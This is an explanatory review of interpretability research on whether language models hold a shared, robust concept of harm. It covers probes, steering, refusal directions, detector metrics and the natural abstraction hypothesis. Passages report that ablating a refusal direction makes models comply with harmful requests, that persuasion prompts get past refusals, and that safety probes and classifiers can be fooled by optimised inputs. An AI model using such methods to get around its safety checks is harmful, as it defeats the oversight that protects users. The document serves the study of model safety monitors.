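# Whether neural networks learn shared and stable concepts of harm and hostile intent

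## What an internal concept of harm would be, and how researchers look for one

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal weights until it produces the right outputs. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Companies that make chat assistants usually train their models further to decline requests that would help someone do harm. A model that declines the right requests must have some internal way of telling them from ordinary ones, and researchers can look for it because they can inspect every number the network computes. Researchers disagree about whether they have found a concept of harm, roughly in the sense that a person has one, or a set of cues, such as certain words or ways of phrasing an instruction, that happens to sort their examples correctly.

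### Four meanings of "harm"

Part of the trouble is the word. In this research "harm" covers at least four things:

- a dangerous topic, such as explosives or malware, whatever the writer wants with it;
- a harmful outcome, meaning that somebody ends up worse off if the model complies. A person who asks which cleaning products to mix for a spotless bathroom intends no harm, and a careless answer can still fill the room with toxic gas;
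- a harmful aim in the person asking;
- hostility in an agent that the network reads about or watches: the poisoner in a detective novel, say, or a triangle chasing a circle across a screen.

Requests can easily share a topic or wording but differ in intent or harmfulness. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety refusals, uses the question of how to make fire without matches for two different askers, a camper learning survival skills and someone planning a crime who may need to burn the evidence. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) instead includes safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, for example in homonyms, figures of speech and questions about history. *PL-Guard* (2026), a filter for language models, labels requests for practical help with wrongdoing separately from fictional, figurative or analytical mentions of it.

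Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes H = h(T, I, C), meaning that whether a request counts as harmful (H) depends jointly on its text (T), the intent behind it (I) and the context of use (C), including who has authorised what. For example, analysing a malicious program after a break-in and adapting it for the next break-in require much the same vocabulary. A model receives only the text, including any hints it contains about intent and context, so it could at most have a concept of the aim that a request expresses.

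A detector of one kind of harm can be mistaken for a detector of another because the usual test data don't separate them. Many experiments take their harmful examples from AdvBench, a collection of 520 bluntly harmful instructions, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. A typical AdvBench request combines a dangerous topic, a harmful outcome and a harmful aim, while a typical Alpaca request has none of these. A classifier that detects only the topic will therefore score as well as one that detects the aim.

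A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may have learned something other than harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all end in a full stop, while the harmless ones in Alpaca almost never do, so the final punctuation mark alone separates the two sets nearly perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed that mark before fitting anything, but differences in vocabulary are harder to remove. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes detectors for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that rely on technical terms and therefore flag harmless discussion among biologists.

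### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The smallest model in Llorente-Saguer's experiments has 24 layers and 896 numbers in each activation, so one can picture an activation as a point in 896-dimensional space.

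A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) denotes the activation at layer l for an input x as f_l(x). The probe g receives only this activation, not the text, and maps it to a label, here "harmful" or "harmless".

One of the simplest probes takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Average the activations of the harmful examples, average those of the harmless ones, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

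$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The vector w is a direction in activation space. Researchers call it a harmfulness direction when the two groups are harmful and harmless requests. A new item with activation x gets the score s = w · x, its projection onto w, which measures how far the item lies along that direction.

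Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 896. Three harmful requests have activations (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), and three harmless ones have (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8). Projected onto w, the harmful requests score 6.4, 8.6 and 8.4, and the harmless ones 2.2, 3.6 and 2.6. The threshold is 5.3, halfway between the mean scores of 7.8 and 2.8. A new request at (4, 4) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6, so the probe narrowly classifies it as harmful. A request at (12, 1) would score 8.0, more than the average harmful example, although it is far from both groups. Because the projection keeps only one number, a probe can classify an input by a wide margin even when that input is unlike any example used to fit the probe.

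The researcher also has to choose a layer and decide whether to use the activation at the last token or combine the activations from all the tokens. Llorente-Saguer tried both token methods at the same layer of the same models. The resulting directions lay about 73 degrees apart, yet each detected harmful requests well. It is therefore slightly misleading to speak of "the" harmfulness direction of a model.

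Researchers can also use a direction to change the network's activations, which is called steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations in mid-computation, or subtract whatever part of the activations lies along it, and observe how the output changes. In the example above, adding 5w to the harmless request at (2, 3) moves it to (5, 7), the position of one of the harmful requests. If the model then treats the harmless request as it would have treated the harmful one, the direction has some effect on the model's behavior.

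### Three grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is readout, in which a probe sorts harmful from harmless items that it has not seen before. This shows that the activations carry information correlated with the label. Belinkov's main criticism is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so an accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Probes even extract a fair amount of information from networks with random weights. One common control is to shuffle the labels and train the same probe again. If it still does well, it is memorising its examples.

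In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a related concept, truth, in Google's Gemma-2-9B and found that much of what a truth probe read had little to do with the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly they affect the model's true-or-false answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

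Evidence is stronger when changing the property inside the network changes behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that readout and steering together are a stricter test than either alone. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, in three model families, the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one that best steers the model toward it.

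Steering does not establish that a direction represents a concept. If a model starts refusing after a push, the push may have moved it toward refusing without changing how it classifies the request. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) describe a more general problem algebraically in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small push α along a vector v, the output changes by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix that records how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and pushes along v and v + v₀ can't be distinguished from the output. Large models have many such v₀, so infinitely many directions have the same effect.

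Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart, yet the outputs differed negligibly. It may be that neither vector had much effect, so their algebraic argument is probably stronger than this experiment.

The strongest of the three grades is transfer, where a direction fitted in one setting also works in another. The new setting may be data from a source not used in the fitting (an out-of-distribution test), another language, or another network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a failure to transfer, again involving truth. Probes that could tell true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so they had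 not been detecting truth.

Passing such a test is less conclusive than failing it. It rules out cues that differ between the two settings, but not cues they share. For example, a probe that detects dangerous topics rather than harm will transfer well from one list of dangerous requests to another. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, traces this problem to the way researchers specify concepts with a set of examples, since any finite set fits many concepts. An image network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane.

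Philosophers who study when a network represents something tend to require several of these findings together, along with further conditions. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires that a part of the model be active when instances of the concept appear, and that tampering with that part disrupt the concept's function. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that an activation carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that the activation be able to misrepresent an input, because such errors explain the model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein, writing about belief, require accuracy, use, one decoding method that works across subjects, and coherence, which includes giving the same verdict on a paraphrase. They treat these conditions as matters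 of degree, which seems right for harm as well, since a network could track harmful aims well in blunt requests but badly in veiled ones.

### Two ways to score a detector

Most of the experiments measure AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the two-dimensional example, every harmful request scored higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1.

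AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which nobody would use. Take 10,000 requests, 9,900 of them harmless and 100 harmful, and two invented detectors:

- With detector A, 30 harmful requests outscore every harmless one. The other 70 each outscore 90% of the harmless requests, which leaves 990 harmless requests above them. The AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93.
- With detector B, 90 harmful requests outscore every harmless one, and the other 10 each outscore only 30% of them. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93.

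If the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless requests, 99 of them, trigger a false alarm, detector A catches 30 of the 100 harmful requests and detector B catches 90. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is therefore 30% for A and 90% for B, even though both have the same AUROC. To catch the remaining 70, detector A would have to flag 990 harmless requests as well.

Even detector B raises 99 false alarms for its 90 catches, so only about 48% of what it flags is harmful. For detector A the share is 23%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula in the context of fake images. If a fraction π of items is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then the share of flagged items that are harmful is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). With d and f fixed, this share falls as harm becomes rarer.

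ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, is a real counterpart to Detector A. Llorente-Saguer tested it and found an AUROC of 0.939 and a detection rate of 30% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

A false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless items used to measure it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, a reasonable stand-in for ordinary traffic. In Schwarz's tests, probes on five models reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad data, and at a fixed threshold they flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Schwarz then applied them unchanged to 70 pairs of requests, each matching a harmful request with legitimate work on the same topic. AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and the probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

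The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, though. Classifiers given only words or character strings did almost as well as the probes on the broad data but scored close to chance on the pairs, at 0.535 and 0.567.

### Convergence and robustness

Two questions about an internal concept of harm are easily confused. The first, convergence, is whether separately trained networks learn the same concept, or concepts that a simple mapping can translate into one another. The second, robustness, is whether a concept still applies to the same things when the wording, the language, the network's training or the optimisation pressure changes. Concepts of harm can be convergent, robust, both or neither.

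| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Convergent** | Networks share a concept of harm that holds up in new conditions | Networks share a shortcut that breaks in new conditions |
| **Not convergent** | Each network has a stable concept of its own, and findings about one do not carry over | Each network has its own collection of cues |

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world supports certain compact summaries that a wide range of learners will come to use. It predicts the top left cell. Agreement between networks is not enough to distinguish that cell from the one to its right. Language models learn from overlapping text, and researchers probe them with the same few datasets, so the networks may agree because of a shared shortcut, such as the full stops in AdvBench. Any competent language model encodes punctuation, so a full-stop detector would appear in all of them and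 agree across them, but it would be useless for finding harm.

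## What the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts about harm

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three claims:

- The world abstracts well. For most physical systems, whatever matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
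- Those summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and speech.
- A wide variety of learners, however they work inside, come to use roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. A few numbers can also be enough to predict things far away in time. For balls bouncing around in a box, these are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume, because collisions scramble all other information about where each ball started.

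If all three claims hold, a network that learns to predict the world will learn roughly human concepts, and researchers can hope to find and specify them exactly. But Wentworth's examples come from physics and engineering, and harm is at least partly a social matter. One reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the social sciences are a notable exception to the pattern that a few variables are enough, and that human values look more like what social scientists study than like a physics problem such as a sled on a slope.

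### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea an exact form. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

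Once you know Λ, seeing one observation tells you nothing more about the other. The second condition is redundancy:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. Real cases usually meet this condition only approximately, so it becomes H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i. Here H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xᵢ, and ε is a small tolerance. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

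Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with equal prior probability. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the next 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them. The bias can also be inferred almost certainly from either batch alone, because each will contain about 300 or 700 heads, give or take about 15. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. It would not be one if X₁ and X₂ were single flips, because after one head the probability that the coin is the 70% one is only 0.7, which leaves 0.88 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

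Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder version in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1. They look at which side comes up more often in each batch of 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree, and seeing one leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other. So the majority side is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because even if you already know that heads is the majority, seeing 900 heads in the first batch would still lead you to expect about 900 in the second. The bias together with the result of the first flip has the opposite problem. It mediates but isn't redundant, because you can't recover the first flip from the second batch. A natural latent has to meet both conditions, so it contains exactly the information that the observations share.

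This matters for convergence because of a theorem about translation. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half works because Alice's latent can be determined from either observation, so it is information the two share. Bob's latent mediates between the observations, so it contains everything they share, including Alice's latent. For the "only if" half, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which is what redundancy means. The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In the harder coin example, knowing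 the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists for any given pair of observations, and often none does. It also doesn't prove that a real learner will represent one. For this, Wentworth and Lorell offer only the intuition that a system with limited bandwidth will favour the smallest summary that still mediates between the observations, and that a system with unreliable inputs will track what those inputs have in common. That seems plausible for neural networks, but it is much weaker than the theorem.

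### Three reports of one assault

An invented case can illustrate how well harm meets these conditions. Outside a bar, one man punches another and breaks his jaw. Without speaking to each other, a bystander gives a statement, a hospital doctor writes up the injury, and a security guard takes notes on the camera footage.

| Fact | Bystander's statement | Hospital record | Guard's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
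| The man was injured | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody hit him | Yes | No | Yes |
| The attacker meant to hurt him | Yes, from a threat | No | Yes, from a 20-minute wait by the door |
| The jaw broke in two places | No | Yes | No |
| The punch was unjustified | Needs a norm | Needs a norm | Needs a norm |

The injury alone meets the redundancy condition but not the mediation condition. Someone who knows only that the man was injured can still learn from the bystander that the guard's notes probably mention a punch. Adding the punch to the summary satisfies mediation but violates redundancy, because the hospital record doesn't show whether the man was hit or fell. These three reports therefore have no natural latent under the strict conditions.

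The weak form of redundancy described in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* is a looser condition that works better. It requires all the observations but one to give about the same information as the full set. For example, a die's bias can be estimated about as well from 999 rolls as from 1,000. If any one of the three reports is left out, the other two still establish the injury, the force and, less firmly, the aim. The double fracture does not meet the condition because only the hospital recorded it.

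The reports also share the time, the street and perhaps the colour of a jacket, and mediation requires the summary to include those details too. The summary therefore describes one event, and a concept of harm would have to come from comparing many. Wentworth treats a concept such as "tree" as the statistics of a cluster. Once you know those statistics, individual trees are independent of one another. For harm, the statistics would presumably include that somebody ends up worse off, often through another person's force or deception.

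Now suppose that all three reports mention that the injured man had drawn a knife a minute earlier. One reader believes that a threatened person must walk away if possible, while another believes that a threatened person may strike first. They extract the same facts but disagree about whether the punch was unjustified. The verdict is V = g(Λ, N), where N is a norm that the reports don't contain. "Hostile" is ambiguous because it can mean "aiming to injure", which is a fact about the attacker that a threat is evidence for, or "aiming to injure without good reason", which also depends on N.

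A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made a similar point with other examples. The commenter argued that "trees" is a more plausible natural abstraction than "justice", because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. But the commenter added that if influential people use a concept, it starts to matter for predicting distant events, and so becomes natural after all. Wentworth agreed. For example, whether a court calls the punch an assault will affect where the attacker lives next year and what the newspapers print. Tracking what people in a given place call unjustified should therefore help a model predict human text, even if no fact of physics settles the question. The model would learn a concept of those people's judgments, and its content could differ from place to place.

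Another commenter pointed out that American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height, and that the law changed when aeroplanes made this unworkable. The commenter took this to mean that people reshape concepts to suit their purposes. Wentworth replied that the concept had stayed the same and people had only fixed a bad definition of it. The same disagreement could arise over any law or company policy that changes what counts as "harmful", and it is not obvious what evidence would settle it.

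Even people sympathetic to the hypothesis disagree widely about whether moral concepts are natural. According to *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), an overview of the early debate, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. In *Dialogue* (2026), the AI safety researcher davidad argues that language models have recently grasped a natural abstraction of "Good", though they do not reliably act on it and still often deceive users. The other participant replies that no human or model has discovered such an abstraction, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. The two also disagree about the moral weight of abortion in the first weeks of pregnancy, though they dispute no biological facts.

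### Convergence without naturalness

Networks might agree about harm only because they are built and trained in similar ways. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all needed to move fast through water, but that shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look very different. On this view, learners likewise arrive at the same concept when they share data and pressures, and a change in architecture, training or optimisation may undo the agreement.

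Some of those pressures are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from compression. A learner that treats an apple as one object with a position and a momentum doesn't have to track some 10²⁵ separate quantities. According to the post, even aliens should discover arithmetic and geometry. Aliens of roughly human size would probably also have categories like containers, tools and agents, and if they trained on human data they would learn the concepts of money and promises. By this reasoning, "injury" and "pursuit" should be fairly widespread, while "unjustified" is probably a concept that, like promises, would be learned from human data.

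The post argues that agreement between similar learners is not good evidence that the world supplies stable summaries, though it doesn't deny that some exist. Most of the evidence for natural abstractions, and for the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis, fits this weaker view equally well.

An ordinary image classifier labels photographs much as a person would, but someone can adjust the pixels to make it label a picture of an apple "toaster" with high confidence, while a person still sees an apple with a little noise. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggest that people and classifiers agree in most cases, and that an attacker searches for the exceptions. They gave the classifier each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with added noise and jitter, and combined predictions from several internal layers. They tested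 it with a standard suite of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Under these attacks, they reported, the classifier labelled about 72% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and about 48% on the hundred-category CIFAR-100.

The post's author was interested in how the attacks that still worked changed the images. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. The author concludes that networks trained on internet photographs converge on human-like visual concepts, provided their architecture makes them classify consistently across scales.

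That conclusion is too strong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had already retrained the classifier with the original code and attacked it again. The random noise and the method of combining layers had made it hard for standard attacks to work out how to change the image. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the noise and built their attacks on a version that combined the layers more simply. Accuracy under attack dropped from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. A person could recognise some of the successful changes but not others. The example is therefore poor evidence that a multi-resolution design gives a network human concepts. It is better evidence for the author's worry that two concepts can agree on ordinary inputs but differ when someone optimises against one of them.

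The author raises the same worry about morality. Some people believe Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 learned a general concept of good. If that concept is only convergent, it may match the human one in almost every case and still fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

Several readers doubted that the two hypotheses are really distinct. One couldn't see how features of the world would differ from concepts shared by learners under similar pressures, since practically every learner needs to predict well and to save time and memory. If agreement required more than that, this reader said, the natural abstraction hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it worth caring about. Another commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that wings evolve repeatedly because the laws of physics permit flight, so the convergence and the laws are two sides of one phenomenon. These replies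 work well for wings and temperature but less well for harm, because language models share an enormous body of human writing in addition to those general pressures.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that colours that cluster tightly in one coordinate system may not do so in another, so a "natural" cluster needs a natural choice of coordinates. A defender replied that the theory uses information rather than distance, and that a concept can still be recovered after a smooth distortion destroys the visible clusters. If so, a network could have a natural concept of harm that no single direction captures, and a linear probe could miss it.

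### How different may the learners be?

The rival view keeps the convergence and drops the naturalness. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) attacks the convergence as well, by asking how much two systems must have in common before their disagreement counts against Wentworth:

- Sensors. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue".
- Environment. Someone who has never encountered a laptop will have no concept of one.
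- Pressures and limits. In an invented game on a 6-by-6 grid, a player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program under pressure to be short will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A program with unlimited memory can list the right move for each of the 36 pixels and use neither.
- Goals. If the points depend instead on the outer rim and the inner square, an otherwise identical player will learn those categories and ignore the halves.

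If defenders excuse every such case, the author says, the hypothesis shrinks towards the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

One defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it predicts convergence only among learners whose environments are mostly the same. Different sensors would only delay convergence, the defender argued, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but still came to use both concepts. Different pressures and goals shouldn't prevent it either. If learners with fairly general capabilities failed to converge despite sharing an environment, that would be one of the most standard ways to falsify the hypothesis. A weak system may use only some of the natural abstractions, but it should still draw them from the same discrete set.

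The defender also explained why capable systems would use natural abstractions. Reasoning at the lowest level is correct but takes far too much computation, while using a bad summary takes little computation but gives wrong answers. To reason both correctly and efficiently, a system has to use natural abstractions. This answers the pixel game, where the listing strategy works only because the world has 36 pixels.

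The reply most relevant to hostile intent is that two players on the same board must each predict what the other will do. The player who cares about halves then has a use for "outer rim", because the opponent acts on it. Similarly, a learner with no moral concerns would still gain from recognising that one agent is trying to injure another, if such agents affect what happens next. It would gain less from judging whether the agent should do so.

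Appealing to capability makes the hypothesis harder to test, because whenever two models disagree about harm, a defender can say that one was too weak, and many experiments on harm use small models. The claim that abstractions form a discrete set gives critics more to test. Wentworth holds that there is no concept arbitrarily close to "tree" but different from it. The 2021 overview describes John Maxwell's distinction between a "unique" version of the hypothesis, with one right abstraction, and a "useful" version, with a small set of them. Dangerous topics, bad outcomes and harmful aims could all be in such a set. If two networks picked different items from it, that would count against the unique version but not the useful one. A smooth range of slightly different harm concepts would count against both.

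### Five predictions

If harm, or some part of it, is a natural abstraction, five things should be true of neural networks.

1. The concept appears in unrelated models. Both hypotheses predict this for language models, which learn from overlapping text. Agreement would separate the hypotheses better if the models had little data, design or purpose in common.

2. It exists before safety training. Human writing is full of injuries, threats and crimes, and either hypothesis expects a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to have picked the concept up. A positive result rules out the idea that safety training created the concept, but it favours neither hypothesis.

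3. It survives a change of language or medium. This separates the two partially. Texts in different languages still come from people with similar lives, and many are translations, so shared data could explain a good deal of transfer. A move from text to pictures or moving shapes removes more of what the learners share, and success there would favour Wentworth more.

4. It extends to unfamiliar examples. A natural concept should apply to kinds of harm that were rare or absent in training, whereas a merely convergent one may stop at the edge of the shared data. In practice the test is noisy, because a probe can fail on new examples even when the network underneath has classified them correctly.

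5. It withstands optimisation. This is where the hypotheses differ most. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth hoped that an exact specification of a natural concept such as "strawberry" would leave an optimiser no room to satisfy the wording and miss the meaning. The convergent view expects gaps that an optimiser can find. A commenter drew a distinction that complicates the test. "Strawberry" can mean a fixed summary of strawberries, which an optimiser could game, or it can point to real strawberries and whatever further study would reveal about them, which is harder to game. A harmfulness direction is a fixed summary. An attack that fools a probe may therefore show only that the direction was a crude copy of the network's concept. It would count more heavily against Wentworth if the network itself misjudged the request, and if such failures persisted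 as models became more capable.

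## Whether models separate being harmful from being refused

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that one direction in the activations controls refusal in many chat models. Removing it made a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Other researchers then often treated a request's position along this direction as the model's estimate of how harmful the request was.

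The experiment left open whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues had fitted it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful ones and answers most of the harmless ones. If the direction represents harmfulness, a model without it should no longer be able to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. If it represents refusal, the model may still tell them apart and comply anyway. Of the two, only harm is a plausible natural abstraction, since companies train models to apologise and decline.

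### Four groups of requests at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for places inside the model where harmfulness and refusal are represented separately. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's message. Models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at these tokens, after the model has processed the request. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the entire request at both positions.

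One experiment sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed the other. The model's mistakes help distinguish harm from refusal. A harmful request that the model accepted should lie near the refused harmful ones if the activations at a given position track harm, and near the accepted harmless ones if they track refusal.

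| The model's mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a harmful request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refused a harmless request | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations group by harm at the end of the request, and a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests both grouped by their actual harmfulness in every model.

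Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt. The activations there might still track harm, and the model might accept a harmful request because it has by then misclassified the request as harmless. Clustering alone can't rule this out.

Zhao and colleagues then fitted a direction at each position, the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, they found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two, an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

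That small overlap is weak evidence that the two directions are nearly independent. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size that the smallest Llama 2 model uses, typically have a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, so these two overlap more than chance would predict. Wollschläger and colleagues also show in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that even directions at right angles can influence each other when someone intervenes on one of them, because later layers mix their effects. For example, when Zhao and colleagues pushed harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the models refused them, just as they did after a push along the refusal direction. Counting refusals therefore can't show which of the two directions a researcher has found.

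### The reply-inversion test

To separate the directions' causal effects, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different words. They took a request, such as one for making a cake, and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request, which would normally lead to a refusal, therefore leads to an affirmative answer, while a harmless one leads to "No", a word that models also use when they decline. The researchers then steered the model and checked whether its answer changed.

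| Request | Answer without steering | Steered by harmfulness | Steered by refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The cake example shows that the harmfulness direction can change the model's answer. It shows less about the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" and would have kept that answer if adding the direction had no effect. The bomb example is better evidence. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely, but the answer changed to "No".

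The harmfulness direction produces refusals on ordinary requests and "Certainly" on the inverted question. A change in how the model classifies the request explains both results, while a general tendency to say yes or to say no explains only one, so the direction can't simply be a push toward certain words.

A reader commenting on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model which answers "No" to a yes-or-no question has not refused anything, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name for something that makes the model produce refusing words, which vary with the context. Without the two fixed answers, they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". So the direction may be closer to "reply in the negative" than to a decision not to help.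 The reader acknowledged that the objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction.

The test also doesn't establish which meaning of "harm" the model represents. Pushing the model toward dangerous topics in general could make it answer "Certainly" about a cake, just as pushing it toward harmful aims could.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test on newer models with mixed results. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same strength, the harm direction flipped no replies and even pushed them toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on the Qwen result.

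In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, the average scores of harmful and harmless requests on the harm direction were 5.01 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, that corresponds to an AUROC above 0.999. The harm direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction fitted further downstream. When Reblitz-Richardson instead fitted a refusal direction at the end of the request, its cosine with the harm direction was 0.977, because the two contrasts used largely the same examples. A researcher who fitted both directions at that token would wrongly conclude that harm and refusal are the same thing.

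### A detector that survives harmful training

If a model's activations still group a request with harmful ones even when the model complies, those activations could be used to detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past refusal, they report that Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

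The size of the gap is striking because the test used only prompts whose wording had gotten the language model to comply, yet an activation from the same run still signaled harm. But these prompts are all harmful, so 75% is a detection rate, and a detector that flagged every request would have scored 100%. Latent Guard doesn't flag everything, since it also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models wrongly refused. Those requests are unusual, however, so these results don't establish a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

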